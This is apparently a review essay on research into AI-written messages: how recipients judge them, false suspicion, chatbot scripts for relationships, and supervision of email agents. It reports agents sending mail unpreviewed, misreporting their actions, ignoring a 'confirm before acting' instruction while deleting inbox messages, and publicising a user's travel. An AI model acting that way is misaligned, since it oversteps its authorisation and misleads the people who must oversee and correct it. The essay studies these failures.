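Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, did randomise whether participants had reason to suspect AI use. Each of the 647 American participants read one email from someone called Alex, either a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a job application or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written every email. The researchers told some participants that Alex wrote every word, others that Alex had generated the email with AI and changed nothing, and a third group that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average.

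| What readers knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as if Alex had written the email. Those who heard that Alex might have used AI thought less of Alex, and those who were certain of it thought much less. This shows that suspicion harms the sender, which the 2023 study could only suggest.

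The doubtful readers' score lies about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score: (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2. Zhu and Molnar infer that these readers thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that AI had written the email. This assumes that readers average their impressions of a human-written and an AI-written email, weighting each by how likely they think it is. A reader might instead think the two equally likely and give Alex the benefit of the doubt.

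Work from 2026 supports the idea that AI text can improve a sender's image when recipients don't notice it. The political paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues also had this effect, although they were much longer than suggested replies.

Alex's unedited email is an extreme case, and many people use AI for only part of a message. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the share of a text attributed to AI in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts ranging from a gratitude letter to an encyclopedia entry and rate the author. Participants were then told that AI had "generated or edited" some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, saw those sentences highlighted and rated the author again. The percentages were invented, since GPT-4o had produced all the texts, so a change in ratings could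 not reflect a difference in quality.

Disclosing AI use generally made authors seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. The drop was steepest in social and interpersonal writing, where participants felt that sincerity and effort were lacking. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it. But participants rated the same author before and after the disclosure, which encourages people to change their ratings, so the drop may be smaller in everyday life.

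Recipients seem to object mainly to the missing effort. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people react less to the AI itself than to the belief that the sender outsourced a personal task. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher that fits this. People found apologies written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but the effect was weaker when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

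### People wrongly suspected of using AI

If people are judged harshly when suspected of using AI, and readers are poor at guessing who used it, some people will be penalized for help they never had. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested who those people are likely to be. In three experiments with a total of 940 usable participants, people read press releases attributed to invented freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested their gender, race or nationality. People had written all of the releases, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare words, such as changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

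Participants thought AI had probably or definitely written 42.2 per cent of the releases credited to men and 35.3 per cent of those credited to women. The gap appeared only in the wordy releases. The figures for White and Black freelancers were 40.2 and 37.2 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants suspected AI more often in releases credited to East Asian freelancers than in those credited to White American ones (42.0 against 35.1 per cent), but this difference was no longer reliable after accounting for writing style.

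Participants were much less inclined to hire any freelancer they suspected of using AI. They put their likelihood of hiring at around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the release, and around 40 when they were sure AI had. As in the 2023 chat study, the cause could run the other way, because readers who disliked a release may have concluded that AI wrote it. Participants were also alert to AI use because Kadoma and colleagues had told them that freelancers might have used it.

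Detection software can also wrongly flag people's writing as AI-generated. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Weixin Liang reports a test of seven early detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of these essays to AI, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that comparisons between different groups of writers can't separate language ability from topic and personal style. The test is also too old to show how often current detectors make such mistakes.

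A detector may therefore flag a second-language writer's own words as AI-generated, while an AI's version might pass as the work of a fluent human. Röttger and colleagues found that AI paragraphs roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took the writer for a native speaker.

In a 2023 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had wrongly accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, and some may have had reason to deny using AI.

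### Different expectations of oneself and of others

People expect others to use AI more freely than they would themselves. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, showed people tools that alter text, voices or video. When 477 people in Britain compared open and secret use side by side, they rated open use as more acceptable (3.41 against 2.72 out of 5). In a second study, 765 Americans each considered either open or secret use, and the difference shrank to about three points out of 100, which could be due to chance. People seem to care about disclosure mainly when something reminds them of it.

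In the American study, people who judged their own likely use put it at 40 out of 100, while those who judged other people's put it at 71. A ten-point rise in how acceptable people found such use went with a 7.8-point rise in the use they expected of themselves, but only a 3.4-point rise in the use they expected of others. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use these tools irresponsibly.

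That conclusion is slightly too strong. A person may expect others to follow their own ideas of what is acceptable, which would weaken the link without implying that those people are irresponsible. Participants were slightly more accepting of other people's use than of their own (58 versus 53 out of 100).

Purcell and colleagues also say that people overestimate how much others use AI, but they didn't measure anyone's actual use. Zhu and Molnar found signs that people underestimate it. Their participants guessed that 42 per cent of Americans, and only 34 per cent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, had *ever* used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone. Yet 46 per cent of the participants had done so in the previous two weeks. But people who take online surveys may use chatbots more than most, so neither study settles the question.

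Someone can believe that most people use AI and still not suspect it in a particular message, such as a friend's thank-you note. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers behaved this way.

### The objection that generated text is not communication

Robbins and Blundell (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Losing Our Voice?*. They argue that communication expresses someone's intentions, feelings or views, and that because an AI system has none, its output expresses nothing, however human it sounds. In their view, a person who sends generated text has replaced communication with an imitation. They compare an AI-written apology to sending one's mother to apologise because she is better at it.

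On their account, the harm extends to people who never use AI. Readers can't tell AI's imitation of sincere writing from the real thing, so they come to doubt all of it, including letters that people wrote themselves. Sincere writing then loses its value, and some people stop trying because their own words look clumsy beside the AI's. Clumsiness might become a sign of sincerity for a while, but AI can imitate mistakes too.

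The best reply is that the employee is the one communicating, not the software. People have long sent printed cards and signed letters that a secretary drafted, and these count as their messages because they chose to send them. If the employee reads an AI's apology, agrees with it and sends it, she has apologised. Unlike in the example of the mother, she hasn't sent someone else to do it. Her colleague may value the apology less because it took less effort, but she has still apologised. The reply fails if she never read the text, because then she didn't know what she was saying and can't have meant it.

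Robbins and Blundell concede that a person can transform AI output so much that it becomes human expression, and that it matters whether the AI was carrying out what the person wanted to express. But they add that the audience can't know whether that happened, so the distrust remains.

This last point is the strongest part of the argument and doesn't depend on their definition of communication, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zhu and Molnar's readers showed no general distrust when nobody mentioned AI. When the researchers raised the possibility that AI had been used, readers scored Alex about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than did readers who knew Alex had written the email. A sender who had written every word would have been marked down just as much. How far trust erodes may therefore depend on how often readers wonder whether AI was used, and they may well wonder more often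 now than in November 2024, when the experiment took place.

### Editing that recipients cannot see

Teachers face this problem because parents and students judge them by how hard they appear to work. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Teachers tended to give AI work that they could check against an outside standard, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. Nine of the 13 accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or more extensive help with them, but 11 would not use AI to encourage or comfort students.

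The teachers disagreed about using AI for messages to parents. Three would edit an AI draft, two would use AI only for ideas or checking, and two would not use it at all. One teacher's answer depended on the message, and five gave no clear position.

Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though they could check its marking against answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own work. Another teacher thought that parents who discovered AI-written messages would conclude that the school didn't care about their child.

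The one student in the study used a different standard, accepting AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work and rejecting feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading. Farooq and colleagues conclude that people treat disclosure as information about whether the teacher reviewed the text. However, they interviewed no parents, and most of the evidence is teachers' predictions about how others would react.

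A recipient who cares whether the sender reviewed an AI draft cannot see this directly. Suppose the employee spends five minutes correcting an AI draft so that she accepts the right share of the blame. If her colleague never thinks about AI, he credits her with the whole email, as he would have if she had sent the draft untouched. If he suspects AI, he may discount the whole email, including the sentences she rewrote. Her editing can still improve what the email says, as editing seems to have done in the legislative experiment, but she may get no credit for the effort.

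Senders therefore have little reason to be open about AI. An employee who discloses AI help risks making a worse impression, while a colleague who pastes in an AI draft without saying so risks this only if somebody notices. A plain label doesn't solve this. Nakano and colleagues' label, "generated or edited", would cover both a sentence that AI wrote and one in which it fixed a comma.

Farooq and colleagues propose that teachers report their review instead. A tool would record the changes and draft a statement for the teacher to confirm, for example that she had marked the work against a particular rubric and "rewrote the comments on questions 3 and 5". Unlike a label, this tells the student what the teacher did. But a careless teacher could confirm the statement without having thought about the changes, and once such statements are common, readers may doubt them too. Details that only the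 sender could have supplied, such as what a student said in class last week, may be more convincing. Farooq and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether reporting the review changes how much students and parents trust the message.

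## Handing over whole messages: scripts for personal conversations and agents that send them

A person who edits an AI draft decides what the final message says, even if the recipient gives her no credit for it. Some people leave the whole message to AI. They ask a chatbot what to say to a partner or parent and send its answer word for word, or they give an AI agent access to their accounts and let it write and send messages for them. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer at least sees the words before they go out, but an agent may send messages its user hasn't read.

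### Scripts for partners and relatives

The largest study of such scripts comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Like self-congruence, this standard concerns whether an action suits the person, not who carried it out. In one of their examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she understood the plan and knew her own view of it.

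A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. *Action distortion potential* arises when someone largely delegates value-laden actions to the AI. On their scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the decision counts as mild, while one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. Because the scale measures how much people delegate and not how well the result suits them, a person who gets exactly the words she wanted can score as high as one who sends words she will regret.

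AI models, rather than staff, read the conversations, using a system called Clio. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated and summarised the rest. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, using illustrative quotations instead of users' actual words. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard, because a program that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

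Besides action distortion, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The moderate or severe action distortion potential that the researchers found most often involved complete scripts and most often concerned personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users returned 50 to 100 times or more for the next romantic message, and Claude gave them the wording, the emojis and the timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). By contrast, the young adults Wan and Hwang interviewed mostly described taking the AI's advice in close relationships but choosing their own words.

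In about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately. The model's summary of these cases includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "like playing someone else's game". According to the summary, some recipients rejected or blocked the sender. Across all subjects, about one in 5,500 conversations (0.018 per cent) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way.

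These cases suggest that a person can read a message, approve it, send it and still feel that it wasn't hers. They don't show how often scripts turn out badly. The researchers identified such cases partly by the regret users expressed, and someone whose script led to a reconciliation has little reason to come back and say it didn't sound like her. A person whose message failed may also blame the AI for a rejection she would have received whatever the wording, much as the students in the lifeboat experiment partly blamed the AI when they failed to agree with their partner. But many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think their figure is probably too low.

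Transcripts also rarely show what a person sent or what happened afterward. Someone who types "I'll send this" may copy the script, rewrite it or decide not to send it. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a relationship over several weeks. They also studied only one company's chatbot.

### What users' ratings could teach a model

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, meaning they could lead users to act against their own values, got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those that could distort beliefs or value judgments. But ratings were well below average where there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values. People seem to like getting scripts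 but dislike the results of using some of them.

This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. In a common method, they train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people would favour, then reward the chatbot for replies that score well. If people judge a script before they know how the recipient will react, the chatbot could learn to write more scripts, including ones that users later regret. The ratings are only weak evidence of this, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply in which the chatbot asked what they wanted to say. Many scripts may also deserve the positive ratings they received.

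The researchers therefore directly tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations that were likely to draw disempowering replies and had Claude write 32 replies to each. Another model classified which replies supported disempowerment, for example by settling a question of values for the user. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew. It would have risen if the model favoured such replies and fallen if it disfavoured them.

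So this preference model didn't reproduce the bias in the users' ratings, but it wouldn't have corrected a chatbot's habit of writing scripts either. That correction would have to come from another part of training, such as the developer's written rules for the model. The test was also imprecise, because the judging model sometimes treated identical advice differently when one reply added a phrase like "but you know best", which makes little difference to someone who is about to copy the script.

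### An email nobody previewed

A person who sends a script has read it first, but an agent can send a message its user hasn't seen. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. In one task, the agent used meeting notes and project files to write an email asking a professor for clarification, and sent it without showing it to the students.

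| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent did more than the person would have authorised, even though it did the work well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". In Bandura's terms, the student had authorised a proxy to act but lost the chance to correct it.

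All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. Their agreement is less striking because the researchers had asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, and sending is the obvious answer for an email. The email's quality may also have influenced their answers, since the email got the lowest rating for success. Their wish for a preview is still convincing, because they wanted the agent to ask first far more strongly than in any other task, even though they knew the message was going to a test account.

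Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. They note that the assignment check had higher stakes but drew no such reaction. But there the agent only identified the right file, and the students could check its answer before submitting anything. The email also differed from the other tasks in several ways, as the researchers acknowledge. An experiment in which the same agent sometimes shows the email before sending it and sometimes doesn't would be a fairer test.

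People who want a preview may not use it to change anything. In the legislative experiment, staff sent about a quarter of the AI drafts unedited. A preview still lets the sender stop a bad message and see what it says, which she needs to know when the professor replies.

### What an agent may tell other people

An agent that writes a message also chooses which facts go into it. Suppose the employee's colleague told her privately that his figures were late because his child was ill. An agent with access to her mailbox could include this in a reply that also goes to their manager. Including it would explain the delay and help her case, but the colleague might be furious.

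Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied which disclosures of private information people find acceptable. Each of 169 Americans considered ten situations, from a pool of 60, in which someone shares private information. For each situation, they accepted or rejected nine versions of a message, which varied in how detailed they were and how clearly they identified the person concerned. In one situation, the sender tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived violence by a partner. The vaguest version mentions only "a friend of mine" who is settling into healthier habits. The most revealing version names her and the place where she attends a support meeting. Participants took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Some imagined that the sender wrote the message, and others that the sender's AI assistant sent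 it automatically.

Delegating messages to an AI made recipients less tolerant of names and other identifying details, though they didn't reject more messages overall. When the message was about the sender, the share of recipients who accepted versions that named the sender fell by 28 to 30 percentage points. The fall was 13 to 15 points when the message was about somebody else. Recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages about other people if these were anonymous.

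Privacy may not explain all of this. When people share their own news, their account usually shows who they are, so a version that begins "Jane here" tells the recipient little new. Participants may also have disliked the idea of software introducing itself as Jane. *From Role to Person* (2026) treats such impersonation as a failure in its own right. It describes agents that share an expert's knowledge when she is busy, and holds that they should never impersonate her or take actions for her.

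An agent would also find it hard to learn its user's limits from her past choices. The same person's judgments in two different situations matched for only 64 per cent of the versions. Two people who took the same part in the same situation agreed on 59 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Disagreement may be lower for routine mail, since Guo and colleagues chose situations in which sharing would break a common privacy norm. They also argue that the agent's user shouldn't be the only one to decide, because the information may belong to someone else. In the example of the late report, the colleague has the most to lose from the agent's reply, and neither the employee's instructions nor her approval would protect him.

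### Failures that a sender may not notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI to find out how delegation goes wrong in practice. They found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 types. Several of these types apply to messages, but their proportions may be different for email because most of the communities' discussion of agents concerned programming.

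In 4.2 per cent of the accounts, the agent did something consequential without asking, as OpenClaw did with the students' email. In 1.2 per cent it asked when it should have gone ahead. In 2.5 per cent it exposed information to people or systems that shouldn't have had it, and in 10.3 per cent it misreported what it had done. An agent that falsely claims to have sent an apology could do the employee more harm than one that refuses to send one, because she would think the matter settled while her colleague waited to hear from her.

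Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of these failures. The types that people judged most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, with a correlation of −.61 between the two rankings. But people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Part of the correlation could therefore arise because people imagine rare failures as both serious and hard to notice. For example, only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information reported having experienced it, though others may have had information exposed without noticing.

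When a message goes wrong, the recipient often has the evidence. If an agent makes an unwarranted promise in an employee's name, she may learn of it only when a colleague asks why she hasn't kept it.

### Why checking every message can cost what the agent saves

The obvious safeguard is for the sender to approve each message before it goes out, but that takes time. Suppose the employee needs three minutes to write a routine reply and two minutes to check an agent's draft properly against the email it answers. One draft in 20 contains a mistake, checking catches four out of five of these, and each one that gets through takes an hour to fix.

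If she lets the agent send messages without her approval, it saves her three minutes per message, but she loses an average of three minutes to its mistakes, so she gains nothing. If she checks every draft, she spends two minutes on each and loses another 0.6 minutes to the mistakes she misses, so she saves only 0.4 minutes per message.

Now suppose that a mistake costs only ten minutes. Sending unchecked saves her 2.5 minutes per message, and checking cuts this to 0.9. In general, checking saves time if

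*C* < *q* × *d* × *L*

where *C* is the time that a check takes, *q* is the share of drafts with a mistake, *d* is the share of mistakes that checking catches, and *L* is the time lost to each mistake that gets through. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2.4 minutes when a mistake costs an hour and 0.4 when it costs ten minutes. She should therefore check the messages that could do real damage and let the others go.

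This calculation leaves out any value she places on knowing what she has said, and it assumes she knows how often the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested what happens when a reviewer is mistaken about that rate. The reviewer was told that 3 per cent of drafts were faulty when the true figure was 30 per cent, and it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to the extra faults it let through. The reviewer was an AI model whose instructions stated how much time checks and missed faults would take, so the result illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how people behave.

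People seem to check less as they get used to a tool. One user of *PersonaMail*, an email-writing system, answered its questions very carefully the first time, needed only a quick look the second time, and increasingly trusted the output by the third. Checking less saves time and is sensible if the drafts are good, but it makes the user less likely to catch a bad one.

Users of agents that work with code and files face many more requests for approval. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about such agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompts showed a technical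 command but not what it would do. A draft email is easier to judge because the sender sees what the recipient will see, but she may still have to reread a long exchange to tell whether the reply is right.

### Three ways to supervise an agent's day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of approving an agent's actions. In a simulation, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

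One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group set rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
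| Time spent supervising | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules cut the number of requests by about two fifths but did not reliably save time, partly because people had to set them. Yan expects the rules to save more time over a longer period, since people set them only once. People also decided little in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about sending or publishing. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

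The AI reviewer had already flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones, but people still approved 46 per cent of the seven. Better detection would therefore not have helped. The group that approved everything spent less than eight seconds on each action, enough time to read a short description but not to check a difficult email.

But approval doesn't always mean that control has failed. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, one of the seven actions, and some may have been glad of the call. Yan counts it as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but someone who understands an unrequested action and wants it is exercising her agency when she approves it. The public post about travelling is more worrying because it tells strangers that the user is away. The post went ahead for 21 per cent of the people who were asked to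 approve every action and for 48 per cent of those whose rules required their approval for it.

Yan can't say why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some participants later and put them all in the rules group. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that approved everything remained reliable. People in all three groups reported high control, so their sense of agency didn't indicate how much they had approved.

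### Choosing which messages to see

The arithmetic supports checking only the messages that matter, but the person then needs a way to pick them out without reading them all. A rule such as "ask before sending anything outside the company" is easy to apply, but it would have missed the employee's reply to her colleague, which is risky because of five words of apology and who else gets a copy.

She could let an AI reviewer choose, but she would be handing over another decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only an automatic reviewer as an alternative to approving actions one by one, and that users may have little or no control over it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, based on 695 reported incidents. They argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent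 does before involving them again, so the same model can leave them with more or less control depending on how it is set up. They call for controls between doing everything by hand and delegating everything.

Telling an agent to ask before acting isn't enough if nothing enforces the instruction. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

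Practice may help people supervise selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Watching for trouble and stepping in can work for a long task, where an agent takes many steps and the user can often reverse the early ones. It works less well for an email, which is sent in a moment and can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

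## Interface designs and assistant behaviour that keep the writer in charge

The sender approves a message after it is written, when she wants to be done with it. Designers can also give her more influence earlier, by changing what the software suggests or what it requires from her before it writes anything. Most of the designs researchers have tested make people feel more ownership of the text, but they usually take extra time or effort, and some increase that feeling without giving the writer more say in the message.

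### Suggestions in the writer's own style

In the postcard study by Draxler and colleagues, training a model on people's own writing didn't increase their sense of ownership, but each group had only 15 people. *Who Owns the Text?* tested a simpler kind of personalisation with 176 people, who each wrote three texts of at least 200 words. They had no AI help with an email proposing a software partnership, sentence suggestions from GPT-4o for a project proposal, and similar suggestions from a "coach" called Emma for a cover letter. The software made a suggestion only when the writer clicked a button.

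A randomly chosen half of the participants also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o described the style of each sample using five characteristics, such as tone and sentence structure, and the software used this description to shape its suggestions.

| | Proposal with AI, compared with email | Cover letter with AI, compared with email | Personalised suggestions, compared with standard ones |
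|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Rated quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| AI's share of the text | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

The first two columns compare different kinds of writing, so they can't show how much of the change was due to AI. People may feel more attached to a cover letter about their own career than to an email about an invented partnership, in which case AI reduced ownership by more than the table suggests. Only the last column is a fair comparison, because both halves did the same tasks.

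People with personalised suggestions accepted more AI text and still felt more ownership. In most of the other experiments, accepting more AI text went with feeling less ownership. This supports the idea, which Kadoma and colleagues could only suggest, that ownership depends on whether the words sound like the writer as well as on how many of them she accepts. Without personalisation, the cover letters tended to be full of phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

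Part of the gain may have come from supplying the writing sample. People who have just provided their own writing expect the suggestions to sound like them, and may therefore think they do. That could explain why Draxler and colleagues, who told both groups of participants that they had a personal model, found no gain. The suggestions may also have felt familiar without preserving much of the writer's style, since models asked to keep an author's voice when rewriting have done so poorly. Personalisation didn't change the workload, but people had to give the software a sample of their writing, which they may not want a company to keep.

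### A style description the writer can edit

A writer has more influence over a description of her style if she can read and correct it. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that analyses the document after every 100 new characters and keeps a plain-language account of the writer's style, which she can open and edit like any other document. She can also mark passages she likes or dislikes, say why, and return to an earlier version of the style. A separate page holds background facts for the AI to use. The employee with the late report could add that her colleague's figures arrived late, which an ordinary email assistant wouldn't know.

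Eighteen employees of a large technology company, all in jobs that involve a lot of writing, used the editor to revise a travel blog post and write a short story. On average, they rated their feeling of control over the experience 4.00 out of 5, but their sense of ownership of the result only 3.44. Nobody used a comparison editor, so the study can't show whether the special features caused the feeling of control.

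The style description changed about 6.7 times per task. About half of these changes were automatic, and fewer than two came from people editing the description themselves. People opened it about five times per task, so monitoring it took some effort. Yeh and colleagues also found that people wanted finer control over the output, such as accepting only part of a generated passage. Several wanted to store more than one style. Having multiple styles would matter even more for messages, because most people write differently to their manager than to their sister.

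### What longer prompts restore

A writer can also influence a draft by telling the AI more before it starts. In the first experiment in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words. They wrote one themselves and gave GPT-3.5 a prompt of a set length for each of the others.

| | Ownership (1 to 7) | Time spent writing | Mental demand (1 to 7) |
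|---|---|---|---|
| 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 5.3 min | 1.61 |
| 50- to 100-word prompt | 3.90 | 3.9 min | 2.68 |
| 150- to 200-word prompt | 4.57 | 8.4 min | 3.90 |
| No AI | 6.29 | 9.5 min | 4.10 |

The average for three-word prompts is surprisingly long, but those times varied so much that a few slow people may explain it.

Prompts of 50 to 100 words seem to offer the best trade-off between ownership and time. They closed 47 per cent of the gap in ownership between three-word prompts and writing alone, and took about 40 per cent as long as writing alone. The longest prompts closed 62 per cent of the gap but took nearly as long as writing the story. In a second experiment, with 34 people, prompts of at least 200 words brought no more ownership than prompts of at least 150 (4.54 against 4.69), and both stayed well below writing alone (6.19), even though writing a 200-word prompt to get 200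 words back takes most of the work of writing the text oneself.

For an email, this suggests telling the AI which points to make and letting it write the sentences. The employee could write that the report will come on Thursday, that the figures reached her late, and that she doesn't want to embarrass her colleague. Those instructions are enough to decide the email's content, though she would still have to check that the draft follows them. The numbers may not be exactly the same for emails, because people usually care more about the plot of a story than about the contents of a work email.

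### Making short prompts harder to send

People rarely write long prompts unless something makes them, so the same researchers tried a button that people had to hold down if their prompt was short. The wait shrank as the prompt grew and disappeared at 150 words. In an experiment with 156 people, the average prompt grew from 35 words with an ordinary button to about 75 with a maximum wait of either 20 or 60 seconds. The longer maximum made no difference, apparently because people either decided to write more or put up with holding the button.

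A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested whether such obstacles also increase ownership. It compared an ordinary button, the delayed button and a slider that people had to move up and down, as many as 225 times for a very short prompt. The median ownership score among 29 people was 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. Effort rose from 4 to 20 with either obstacle, and frustration also rose.

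With each obstacle, though, 16 of the 29 people sent a prompt no longer than the one they had first tried to send. Ownership also correlated more strongly with mental demand (.50) than with prompt length (.28). One participant said the slider created a slightly deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it". Moving a slider adds nothing to a story, so some of this ownership seems to have come from effort that had no effect on the text. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone used the ordinary button first.

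The researchers then added AI-written questions to help people expand their prompts, such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story. With these questions, another 30 people wrote prompts with a median length of over 150 words when they faced the delay or the slider. But they did not feel reliably more ownership than the people in the first experiment, whose prompts were about 100 words shorter. Ownership may have reached its ceiling, or people may have felt that details they added in response to the AI's questions were less their own.

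### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

Designers call obstacles like these *friction*. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power. They used a different interface for each paragraph, including an ordinary chatbot and a page with no AI.

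| Interface | Ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 |
| Reply visible only while holding down four keys | 3.00 |
| Writer attempts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Reply limited to one sentence | 3.38 |
| Prompt of at least 20 words, reply about half as long | 3.92 |
| Chatbot asks questions and never answers | 4.25 |
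| No AI | 4.71 |

All six kinds of friction increased writers' sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, but they also increased workload and time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the questions or the 20-word minimum. All six took longer on average than writing without AI, which also gave the strongest sense of ownership. For a text this short, then, a person who wants to feel that it is their own would do better to write without AI. Friction might compare more favourably on a long report, where AI can save more time.

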